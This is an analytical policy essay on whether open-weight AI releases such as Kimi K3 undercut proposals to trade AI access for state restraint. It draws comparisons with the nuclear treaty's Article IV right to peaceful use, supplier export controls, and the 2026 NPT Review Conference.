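# Open-weight AI release and bargaining power over AI restraint: the comparison with the right to peaceful nuclear use

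## Open-weight models and proposals to trade AI access for restraint

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. In an access bargain, states receive AI technology, or a share of the gains from it, in return for restraint (safety rules, inspection, or limits on dangerous development). Researchers have proposed several such bargains since 2024. Over the same period, developers, with Chinese companies in the lead, have released increasingly capable models for free, and a government can download them whether or not it has agreed to a bargain.

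The idea of trading access for restraint comes from nuclear diplomacy. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, President Eisenhower explained how the United States would promote peaceful uses of the atom while containing its dangers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 gave the trade a legal form. Most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and Article IV recognised their right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The AI proposals borrow this structure but offer models, chips and money instead of reactors and fuel.

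### What a developer gives away with the weights

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that applies them to an input. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the parameters that represent how strongly the nodes of a neural network connect to one another. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the weights as capturing what the model has learned. Anyone who obtains a copy of them has the product of the training run without having paid for it.

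Most people who use AI never handle the model's weights. They use an app or an API (an interface through which one program calls another), and the model runs on its owner's servers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts a model can monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a customer, or withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this with a copy on somebody else's machine. The holder of that copy can train it further for a new purpose, remove its safety mechanisms, compress it to run more cheaply, and pass the result on, all without the developer's knowledge.

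An open-weight release includes less than a strictly open-source one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that most models labeled "open source" come without their training data and training pipeline. Users can run and alter such a model but cannot repeat the training that produced it.

The same framework, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes open-weight release as "one-directional". A company can open a closed model at any time, but it cannot close an open one, because people can copy the files. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers post models, can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues grant that this puts a real obstacle in the way of casual users. Taking a model down does not remove copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. Open models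 are also harder to correct. A host can fix a closed model for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open model can publish a better version but cannot make anyone adopt it.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, took one model from hosted access to open weights within eleven days. It announced the model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in *Kimi K3* (2026) on 16 July 2026, made it available immediately through its own apps and API, and promised the full weights by 27 July. Until the weights were released, outside developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out. Three days after the launch, Moonshot also stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy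 is changing the race*.

The weights came out on 27 July. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, found seven providers already selling access to K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, most of them at Moonshot's own price. If Moonshot deleted its files, the other hosts would still have their copies.

Moonshot conceded at launch that K3 trailed the strongest closed models of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported that K3 ranked fourth in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark scores. So from late July, even a state that could get no other model could have one not far behind the best on sale.

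Running K3 as Moonshot AI recommends requires far more expensive hardware than storing it. According to Moonshot AI's model card, K3 stores its weights at four bits each, so its 2.8 trillion parameters take up at least 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Only 104 billion of the parameters are active at any one step, which reduces the computation needed, but the company still recommends a linked system of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that AI runs on.

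The only terms Moonshot AI attached to Kimi K3 are in its licence, which lets anyone use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the model free of charge. Two conditions apply to large businesses. A company that sells model access as a service, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to internal use, so a ministry can run K3 for its own staff without paying Moonshot or signing an agreement. Beyond a general duty to obey applicable law, the licence has no terms on safety practice, inspection or the user's country, which an access bargain would cover.

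### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is the proposal closest to the nuclear bargain. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI who previously worked at OpenAI, built it from three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, at home and to common standards aimed narrowly at catastrophic risks. The members that gain most from AI would share the benefits, above all with member states in the Global South. All members would coordinate to stop outsiders from developing or obtaining high-risk systems, largely through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

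The offer would come from the United States and its democratic allies, which according to O'Keefe account for more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. It would be open to most states willing to keep the terms. They could choose from subsidised use of deployed models, help adapting models to local needs, dedicated computing capacity for running them, training, and cash. In return, they would adopt the safety rules and help enforce the controls. O'Keefe treats the benefits as compensation for those burdens. A state that broke the terms would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. In the interview *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024), O'Keefe doubted that the United States could impose such a system without offering an incentive, and thought it potentially immoral to try.

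O'Keefe does not discuss developers who publish their weights, which is a little surprising because the essay names Meta among the four leading American developers, and Meta was already giving away its Llama models. O'Keefe comes closest in warning that a badly designed scheme might let a recipient defect and "walk away with shared assets (e.g., compute and model weights)". Shared benefits would have to withstand that kind of defection, and published weights cannot, because a state can take them without first joining the scheme.

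O'Keefe did expect competition from "more laissez-faire offers for technological aid from China". Such aid still requires a donor government and a recipient government to agree on terms, whereas an open release requires no such agreement. In O'Keefe's defence, the design's power to exclude rests on chips, not models. O'Keefe explained in the interview that data and algorithms are information goods that cost nothing to reproduce, while chips come from a narrow and fragile supply chain. By that reasoning, model weights are information goods too.

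### Resources, access and profits

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), surveys ways to share the benefits of AI, whereas O'Keefe proposed a plan. It groups them by what a donor shares. A donor can share the resources used to build AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and know-how; access to finished systems; or the profits, through cash transfers, a global fund or company equity.

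Dennis and colleagues identify the donors as the companies developing frontier AI and the states that host them, which in January 2025 were chiefly the United States and China. The recipients are mostly low- and middle-income countries. Two of the three motives they describe for sharing AI benefits, economic development and technological self-determination, are altruistic, and donors acting on them ask for nothing in return. The third motive is geopolitical, and donors acting on it want recipients to adopt common safety standards. All states may gain from such standards, yet each has some reason to ignore them, particularly if it fears for its own AI industry. Making AI benefits conditional on taking part gives states more reason to join. Dennis and colleagues cite O'Keefe's plan as an example.

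Unlike O'Keefe, they discuss open models directly. Supporting open models is one of their ways of sharing access, since a free model removes part of the cost of using AI and local developers can adapt it. They also say that open models may make benefit sharing redundant, since people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times and most of the world could already use free models near the frontier. On risk, they note that some forms of access are practically impossible to recall once a capability has spread.

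These passages are in tension with the geopolitical motive. Releasing a model for everyone to download shares access, but it doesn't reward states for cooperating, because states that don't cooperate can download it too. Dennis and colleagues raise redundancy as a problem for benefit sharing in general and do not single out conditional sharing, which it would seem to hurt most. They also note that frontier states could break their promises, leaving a country that had planned around the promised benefits more exposed than before. Recipients might therefore prefer a downloadable model, since nobody can take it back once it is on their own servers.

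The conditional version is still being proposed. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) again links redistributing gains and transferring technology to the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

In a third version of the bargain, the US government would offer other states benefits explicitly in exchange for commitments. Its aim would be either to draw states into a coalition on safe AI development or to protect an American lead long enough to allow more work on safety. The commitments would vary by partner. An ally might take steps to stop the spread of AI weapons, while a rival might halt certain high-risk development or agree not to steal American model weights.

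The possible benefits offered in exchange for restraint fall into four groups: money and other resources, such as aid or power grids; access to frontier AI, such as monitored use of advanced American models; security benefits, such as military protection or defences against biological weapons; and "seats at the table", such as a part in deciding how developers test new models.

This version also separates benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Benefit-sharing leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly unchanged, as ordinary financial aid does. Power-sharing strengthens the receiver enough to shift that balance, for example by giving it the weights of a frontier model, offensive military technology, or a veto over major development decisions. The line is blurred because a large enough irrevocable grant begins to look like power. The distinction matters because a state that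 gives up something big, such as its own advanced AI programme, may refuse benefits alone and insist on power, partly because it doubts that the other side will keep its word.

Under this scheme, the weights of a top model count as power, and Washington would normally offer controlled access instead. It could supply a model one to three generations old, or a narrow one for medicine or logistics, and could monitor, slow or end its use. The proposal assumes that the United States decides who gets what. It does not consider a foreign developer publishing a comparable model, although the appeal of an older American model depends on its being better than anything the recipient could get elsewhere. Tse and colleagues list "Diffusion of Power and Benefit-sharing" as a single advantage of open weights. An open release spreads power and shares benefits at the same time, without anything being given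 in exchange.

### What an offer of access has to beat

In August 2026, a state that builds no frontier models might receive an offer like the one O'Keefe describes, with subsidised use of a leading American model in return for domestic safety rules and help with export controls. The state can now use K3 without signing. The American model is somewhat better but the rules are burdensome, so the state has to decide whether the improvement and the subsidy together justify accepting the rules.

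The subsidy may matter more than the word "free" suggests. Dennis and colleagues estimated that moderate use of a leading closed model, a million tokens (word fragments) in and a million out each month, cost about $18, or roughly 9 percent of monthly GDP per head in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. The same use of K3 also costs $18 at Moonshot AI's prices of $3 per million tokens in and $15 per million out. Publishing the model removed the owner's power to refuse access, but users still have to pay for computing. After such a release, the value of an offer of access depends on how much the recipient still lacks once it has the file, and on whether anyone other than the states making the offer can supply it.

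## What Article IV of the nuclear treaty promised

When the NPT opened for signature in July 1968, the United States and other nuclear suppliers had already spent more than a decade sharing reactors, fuel and research papers. Many of the states that signed had therefore already received some of what Article IV promised. The article has only two paragraphs, but governments still disagree about what it requires. They argued over it again in New York in spring 2026, at the conference that reviews the treaty roughly every five years.

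### The two paragraphs

Paragraph 1 of Article IV, in the text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*), provides that nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Legal theorists since Wesley Hohfeld in the 1910s would call this a liberty, because a state that builds a civil reactor breaks no duty by doing so. Unlike a claim, which consists of a duty that someone owes to the holder, a liberty does not require anyone else to help.

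Paragraph 2 gives parties a claim to help. All parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful use, and all have a right to take part in it. Parties that are able to must also help develop peaceful applications further, especially in states without nuclear weapons, taking into account the needs of poorer regions. In *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, Goodman (2026), who worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for thirty years, treats these as specific obligations that bring concrete benefits to every party. The paragraph specifies who owes help much more clearly than what a given state can expect to get.

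Paragraph 1 also provides that all parties have the same right to civil nuclear energy, "without discrimination". Elsewhere the treaty discriminates openly, since it recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and forbids the weapons to every other party. Paragraph 2 does not repeat the words "without discrimination", so it is open to argument whether a supplier may sell a technology to one party and refuse it to another.

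Finally, the right holds only "in conformity with Articles I and II". Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states may not pass on nuclear weapons or help others make them. Under Article II, no other party may receive them, make them or seek help in making them. This formula omits Article III, but that article still requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The parties added Article III to the formula when they extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

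### A right that states already had

The drafters wrote that nothing in the treaty affects the right to peaceful nuclear use, which implies that the right already existed. Goodman explains it as part of states' broader sovereign right to use natural resources in their own interest. The treaty recognises the right and sets conditions on its exercise, but does not grant or enlarge it.

This limits what the negotiators could trade. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and under international law they remained as free to run civil reactors as any party, without having to open their whole nuclear programme to inspectors. Joining narrowed the liberty, so the liberty cannot have been the payment for joining. What the treaty could offer was an assurance that a ban on weapons would not turn into a ban on reactors, which mattered to industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan, together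 with the promise of help in paragraph 2. (States also had reasons for joining that had little to do with reactors, security above all.)

### What suppliers refused to promise

Some delegations wanted the promise of help to be more specific, above all about enrichment and reprocessing, the two steps of the nuclear fuel cycle closest to weapons. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily, from under 1 percent in natural uranium to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors. The same machines can raise it to the roughly 90 percent that weapon designers prefer. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the plutonium can go into new fuel or a bomb.

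Mexico proposed an amendment that would have guaranteed access to the entire nuclear fuel cycle, but it failed. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a Washington group that campaigns for tighter nuclear controls, the British, Swedish and Burmese delegates objected that making fuel was too close to making bombs. Goodman reports that the negotiators also rejected proposals for a duty to supply nuclear fuel. The United States made clear that the "fullest possible exchange" would not override its laws, its export controls or anyone's intellectual property, or compel suppliers to provide anything. Goodman regards American statements on this point as authoritative because the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the text together.

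In Article V, the drafters made an exact promise about the terms of sale, which Article IV leaves entirely to the supplier. At the time, engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas. Article V promised states without nuclear weapons the benefits of such explosions at the lowest possible charge, with no research costs included in the price. A country could have had a canal dug without ever holding the explosive device. Nobody ever delivered the service, because the technique proved dirty and uneconomic.

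The drafters also put few limits on access, partly because of optimism about nuclear power at the time. Gilinsky and Sokolski (2021) recall in *For the NPT to work, plutonium has to go* a widespread belief in the 1960s that nuclear power would soon take over electricity generation. Governments that expected this did not want a treaty that stood in the way, and settled for inspection.

### What states had shared before the treaty

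In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 8 December 1953, Eisenhower proposed that the governments with nuclear stockpiles, including the Soviet Union, contribute uranium and fissile material to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and allot it to farming, medicine and electricity generation, so the transfer would have been conditional. The agency was founded in 1957 as the IAEA, but it never became the large store of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described, and most sharing went through other channels.

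Bilateral agreements were one channel for civil nuclear cooperation. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had blocked nearly all nuclear sharing, even with Britain and Canada, which had worked on the wartime bomb. A 1954 Act allowed civil cooperation with individual countries, and Turkey signed the first agreement under the Atoms for Peace programme in June 1955. Dozens more followed within a few years. In a typical early agreement, the United States leased its partner up to six kilograms of uranium-235 for a research reactor, in fuel enriched to no more than 20 percent. The partner promised not to use the fuel for weapons, let American officials observe the reactor and the fuel, and returned the fuel after use. Research reactors need refuelling, so the United States could respond to a breach by stopping deliveries.

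The other channel was publication. In August 1955 the United Nations held a conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Delegates came from more than seventy countries, and the organisers received about a thousand papers, many on subjects that had been secret until shortly before. The papers covered reactor design and basic measurements of how uranium and plutonium respond to neutrons. French and American scientists described the chemistry of separating plutonium from used fuel. The United Nations printed the proceedings, which any government could use without promising anything in return and nobody could later recall. The nuclear powers held back one large subject, the methods of enriching uranium.

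In Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, describes Atoms for Peace as an extension of American soft power. Robichaud adds that the nuclear trade it encouraged sped up the spread of enrichment and reprocessing facilities that could produce bomb fuel. The United States supplied nuclear goods first in the hope of gaining influence, and attached restraint as a condition on particular goods. Another decade passed before it asked the recipients to renounce nuclear weapons permanently.

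### The CIRUS reactor

India received help through both channels. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply a 40-megawatt (thermal) research reactor, modelled on one of its own at Chalk River, for a site at Trombay, near Bombay. The United States sold India the heavy water needed to slow the reactor's neutrons. The reactor, which became known as CIRUS (Canada-India Reactor, U.S.), started up in 1960.

Canada supplied the CIRUS reactor on the condition that India use it and its products only for peaceful purposes, and India gave the United States a similar undertaking about the reactor's heavy water. But the agreements provided for no inspection, and the IAEA did not yet exist. CIRUS also ran on natural uranium, which India learned to make into fuel itself. Canada therefore could not use the fuel supply as leverage, as the United States could with reactors that ran on leased enriched fuel.

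India needed a reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel. The chemistry had been public since Geneva. According to a commentary on Energy Central, an energy industry site, the United States also shared designs for reprocessing plants to support India's civil programme. India opened its plant at Trombay in the mid-1960s, and in May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS.

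India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied having broken its promise. The argument had some basis in 1974, because the NPT, completed six years earlier, devoted an article to the benefits of such explosions. Canada rejected the argument and cut off nuclear cooperation, but by then CIRUS needed little that Canada could still withhold. India kept the reactor running until the end of 2010.

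CIRUS falls between conditional and irrevocable transfers. The Geneva papers were irrevocable once published, while the small research reactors remained conditional as long as they depended on leased fuel. CIRUS came with a condition, but Canada could not check or enforce it once India could fuel the reactor itself, so in practice the transfer was almost as irrevocable as the papers.

### What was left to offer in 1968

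By 1968 the Geneva papers were already public, so nobody could offer their contents as a concession, but countries could still offer much else. A country that had read every volume of the proceedings could remain years away from generating nuclear electricity, because it also needed a reactor, the money to build one, trained staff and a supply of fuel. Most power reactors on the market ran on enriched uranium, and the United States produced nearly all of the civil supply outside the Soviet bloc.

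According to Goodman, only six countries generated nuclear power in 1968, and more than thirty do today. The IAEA's yearly spending on technical assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, an increase about 50 percent larger than inflation, population growth and the agency's growing membership can explain. Goodman gives the treaty part of the credit, because donors have paid extra for projects in countries that joined it, as a visible reward for joining. In 2010 the United States and Japan helped start another fund, the Peaceful Uses Initiative. Much of the assistance is unrelated to electricity, including radiotherapy for cancer and the release of male insects sterilised by radiation to suppress sleeping sickness and screwworm.

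The nuclear powers gave away a lot before they asked for the treaty, but they still had plenty to bargain with because fuel, heavy water and industrial plant remained scarce. This precedent is only partly encouraging for open-weight AI. Someone who read a paper on reprocessing still needed nuclear material and a plant to separate plutonium, whereas someone who downloads published weights needs only hardware to run them.

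### Supplier controls

Article III, paragraph 2, made inspection a condition of supply. No party may provide a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, unless the material comes under safeguards. In 1971 a group of suppliers, the Zangger Committee, began working out which equipment this covered, and it published its list in 1974. Exporters call it a trigger list because selling anything on it triggers the safeguards requirement.

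The rule required safeguards only on the material involved in a sale. A state outside the treaty could import a reactor, accept inspection of that reactor and keep its other facilities closed, while a state inside had to open its entire civil programme to inspection. For more than twenty years, states could therefore take part in nuclear trade without joining the treaty, and with less inspection than members faced.

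India's test pushed the suppliers to go further than the treaty required. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which included France, then still outside the treaty, and issued guidelines in 1977. The guidelines are voluntary, and members apply them through their own export laws. They call for particular restraint over enrichment and reprocessing technology, and now also cover dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. In 1992 the members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to buyers whose whole nuclear programme was under safeguards. In 2008, at American urging, they exempted India, which had tested weapons again in 1998 and had still not signed the treaty.

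Developing countries have long complained that these controls violate Article IV. Goodman finds little empirical evidence for the complaint and notes that nothing in the treaty forbids suppliers to set conditions. He also reports the suppliers' view that controls make trade easier by giving sellers confidence about where their goods will end up. The growth in assistance supports Goodman on medicine and agriculture, but it does not address the complaint of a government that wanted an enrichment plant and could find no seller, which is the result the NSG's guidelines aim to produce.

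American presidents also tried to persuade countries to forgo enrichment by offering them something in return, with poor results. In 2004 George W. Bush offered assured supplies of reactor fuel to countries that would give up enrichment and reprocessing. Australia, Canada, South Africa, Jordan, Iran and Argentina were among those that refused, according to The New Atlantis (2011). Jordan and Canada had no enrichment plant but would not give up the option of building one, and some governments suspected that the offer was meant to deprive them of a right.

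The Obama administration sought the same renunciation of fuel-making country by country, and wrote it into some of its civil nuclear agreements. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Inducements*, records that the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan accepted, while Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia resisted. Volpe attributes part of the difficulty to competition, because the American nuclear industry had shrunk and France, Russia and eventually China could supply the same services with fewer conditions. Turkey, for example, later turned down an American request to renounce fuel-making and is building two large Russian reactors. Volpe still thought that inducements could work if they came before a country had built anything that would be expensive to give up.

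### Iran and the right to enrich

In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear activities. Two years later the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and the UN Security Council later imposed sanctions. Iran has maintained throughout that Article IV entitles it to enrich uranium and obliges other states to respect its decision to do so.

Many critics deny that the treaty guarantees a right to make nuclear fuel. In the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Actually, the NPT Doesn't Guarantee a Right to Make Nuclear Fuel*, Henry Sokolski summarises the argument he and Sharon Squassoni base on the treaty's text and the failed amendments. He concedes that senior officials under both Bush and Obama had publicly accepted that Iran had this right. An essay on the New Paradigms Forum argues from the treaty's wording that the right in Article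 IV covers nuclear energy itself, not every technology for producing it.

Goodman's reading seems to me the most persuasive because it keeps permission and entitlement apart.

The treaty contains no explicit right to any particular technology, but it generally permits enrichment and reprocessing if a state accepts safeguards and makes no weapons. The Johnson administration told the US Senate so in 1968. Inspection creates a presumption that the work is peaceful, and a state that hides nuclear activities loses that presumption. On this view, the failed amendments show only that no supplier has to sell Iran an enrichment plant. Whether Iran may build one depends on whether it keeps to Articles I, II and III.

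Since June 2025 the dispute has also been about the use of force. That month Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) lists further strikes in February, March and April 2026. Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA and a severe critic of the attacks, notes that the facilities were under safeguards and that the agency has since lost its continuous record of Iran's nuclear material. Governments that regard Iran as a violator see the attacks differently, but a state deciding whether to accept inspection can see that inspection did not protect these sites.

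### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and, for the third conference in a row, reached no substantive agreement. Peaceful use was less divisive than some other subjects. In the second week, most states welcomed the first draft's paragraphs on wider access to nuclear energy, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*.

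The committee on peaceful uses nevertheless repeated the old arguments, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026). China called for an end to excessive and discriminatory export controls. Cameroon wanted any measure that limits the right to be justified under the treaty and reviewed periodically, and it wanted technical assistance to be free of conditions unrelated to safeguards. Canada objected to a passage in the draft about eliminating "undue constraints", and joined Norway and Japan in arguing that export controls help peaceful trade.

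Enrichment also divided the committee. The British delegate wanted the final document to reflect that the treaty confers no standalone right to enrichment or reprocessing. Iran replied to its critics that the treaty sets no numerical limit on enrichment, so enriching to 60 percent is not in itself prohibited, and it rejected any conditions on peaceful use. Iran is correct that there is no numerical limit, but its rejection of all conditions contradicts paragraph 1, which contains one. Energy Central reported that the American delegate, Christopher Yeaw, had already called Iran's right to enrich "imaginary".

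The conference broke down over a different sentence about Iran. The last draft included the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected it and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft to the delegates. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) suggests that other unresolved differences could also have blocked the draft.

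That draft still had a section on peaceful uses and general language about attacks on civil nuclear facilities, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Because the draft was not adopted, the parties made no new collective commitment on access and did not settle any questions about enrichment or export controls. Article IV remains in force as written, and so do the suppliers' guidelines. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (Khotcholava, 2026) still listed peaceful uses among the subjects that divide the parties. They will hold their next review conference in 2031.

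## The argument that open release leaves nothing to trade

In 1968 the nuclear suppliers still had scarce goods to bargain with. AI developers may have left their governments with less, and one can argue from this that open release leaves nothing to trade for restraint. Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, but several authors have made parts of it, some while reaching quite different conclusions.

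### Four premises

The parts fit together as follows:

1. States that do not build the most capable models want peaceful use of AI from a bargain.
2. Open weights already give them that use.
3. Suppliers cannot withhold anything else of comparable value.
4. States accept restraint only in exchange for something.

If all four are true, developers who publish capable weights leave suppliers with no way of getting these states to accept restraint.

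People who propose access bargains generally assume there is demand for access, as O'Keefe does. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an earlier plan, would have an international body carry out the most advanced research while other developers observed a moratorium. Sharing information with one more country costs little or nothing, so the consortium could give its advances to every member as an extra reason to join.

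Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue most plainly that open weights have already met the demand. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China set up in Shanghai with developing countries in mind. Cheung and Wang compare it with the development bank that China launched a decade earlier. The bank had to arrange finance project by project, but WAICO mainly provides access to models, and in that case, they write, "the benefits have already been handed over". Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, likewise calls open weights one of the most viable routes to AI capacity for countries without large data centres. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts 40 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China that disclose how they build their models.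 Nineteen start from an open-weight model, 17 train from scratch and four do both. These figures show that governments find open models useful, but not that they want nothing more.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) is the nearest source for the claim that suppliers have nothing else to withhold. It argues that AI has no ingredient that suppliers can keep to themselves as they can plutonium. That argument is narrower than the claim, because a supplier can also withhold money, military protection or a vote.

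The word "only" in the last premise is the hardest part of the argument to find in print. O'Keefe doubted that the United States could impose restraint without an incentive, and Dennis and colleagues think benefits could change the minds of states inclined to ignore common standards. Both claims are weaker than the premise. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, even treats reducing risk as the main motive for signing, and trade and other inducements as additions.

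The conclusion fails if any one of the premises is false. If recipient states care less about using models than about money, or about a say in how other countries develop AI, free models do not give them what they would bargain for. If they do want to use AI but cannot get enough out of a downloaded file, perhaps for lack of engineers, a supplier can offer what they lack. If the file does satisfy them, a supplier can still bargain with something else that it controls and they value. And if states adopt safety rules because they fear accidents or attacks at home, the restraint can continue even if suppliers lose their leverage.

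The claims about demand and supply are enough on their own to support a narrower conclusion, that nobody can obtain restraint by offering a model the other side already has. Kimi K3 is enough to establish this for models up to its level. Any stronger conclusion depends on what else suppliers control and on why states accept restraint.

### When a state would join

A state that receives an offer of access can compare what it would gain with what it would give up. It joins if

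**value inside − value outside + security gained by joining ≥ cost of restraint**

Economists call this kind of rule a participation constraint. The value inside is the civil benefit the state would get from AI as a member, including any benefit it could have had without joining. The value outside is the benefit it would get if it refused to join, whether from free models, models it can buy, or its own. The cost of restraint covers inspections, rules for domestic companies, and trade lost by enforcing export controls.

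Security here means protection that a state can get only by joining, such as AI tools for network defense that members share among themselves. If other countries' restraint makes a catastrophe less likely everywhere, a state that stays out is safer too, so that benefit gives it no reason to join.

The following numbers are illustrative. Unrestricted civil use of the best AI models would be worth 100 to some state. Under the agreement it gets 90, because the supplier monitors its use and could cut it off. Outside the agreement, it gets 20 from older free models and a few commercial services. The state loses 40 by accepting restraint, and joining brings no extra security. Joining therefore adds 70 in civil value, well above the loss of 40, so the state joins.

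Then a developer publishes a much better model, and the value of staying outside rises to 70. The supplier's offer hasn't changed, so membership is still worth 90, but the state can now get 70 of that without signing anything. The gain from joining falls to 20, half of what the state would lose by accepting restraint, so it stays out.

| Case | Value inside | Value outside | Gain from joining | Cost of restraint | Decision |
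|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 90 | 20 | 70 | 40 | Joins |
| After the release | 90 | 70 | 20 | 40 | Stays out |
| After the release, with lighter rules | 90 | 70 | 20 | 15 | Joins |

The decision changes when the value outside passes 50, which is 90 minus 40. So the free model does not have to equal the best one. In this example it ruins the bargain once it provides a little more than half of the full civil value, and pointing out that open models trail the frontier is no answer unless they trail it by a lot. (A state too short of chips to run the model well would get less than 70 from it.)

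The state would still join if the supplier dropped its most demanding conditions and so reduced the burden of restraint from 40 to 15. Before the release, the supplier could have asked for restraint with a burden of up to 70, and afterwards it can ask for up to 20. That might still be enough to secure a duty to report serious accidents, but hardly a ban on training large models at home. A release therefore reduces the restraint that the supplier can get in exchange for access, but it leaves the supplier with nothing to trade only if the value of staying outside rises to equal the value of joining.

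The four premises correspond to terms in the condition. If states want peaceful use, that use makes up most of the value inside. If open weights supply it, the value outside comes close to the value inside. If suppliers have nothing else to offer, they cannot raise the value inside again. If states accept restraint only in exchange for what suppliers offer, the security term is zero. No government could put numbers on these terms, and the ministry that wants AI in its hospitals is rarely the one that would have to admit inspectors. The condition is mainly useful for working out whether a change would make states more or less likely to accept restraint.

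### One country's release and another's offer

What a country can get outside an agreement depends on the best model that anyone makes available without conditions. A supplier's offer can therefore lose most of its value even if the supplier keeps all its own models closed. The United States is in roughly this position. Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Hedlin also cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that in July the cyber capabilities of leading open models were only four to seven months behind those of the best closed ones.

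Washington has little power to prevent this. According to Cheung and Wang, an American rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models. The rule exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. By July 2026 the discussion had moved to banning open models by country of origin. Such a ban could stop American companies from using Chinese models, but it would not stop a ministry in Nairobi. Gomes concludes more generally that no single jurisdiction is likely to contain open models by restricting them. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate on Now* (2026) reports that American officials already worry that China's lead in open models will complicate their efforts to stay ahead through export controls.

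A second supplier has a similar effect in ordinary commerce. Lawfare recounts that Ethiopia split a telecoms contract between two Chinese vendors to recover its bargaining power. But Ethiopia had to pay both vendors, and either could have withdrawn. The publisher of an open model isn't a party to the recipient's negotiations and need not know about them.

China's releases weaken its own offers too. A government can download Qwen without joining WAICO, so access to Qwen cannot be its reason for joining. Some Chinese scholars still expect the releases to bring China influence. Cheung and Wang quote Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, who argues that countries using Chinese open models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. That is plausible for software tools and file formats, which users adopt for convenience. It is much less plausible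 for inspection or limits on dangerous research, which burden a state and which it can refuse while still using the model.

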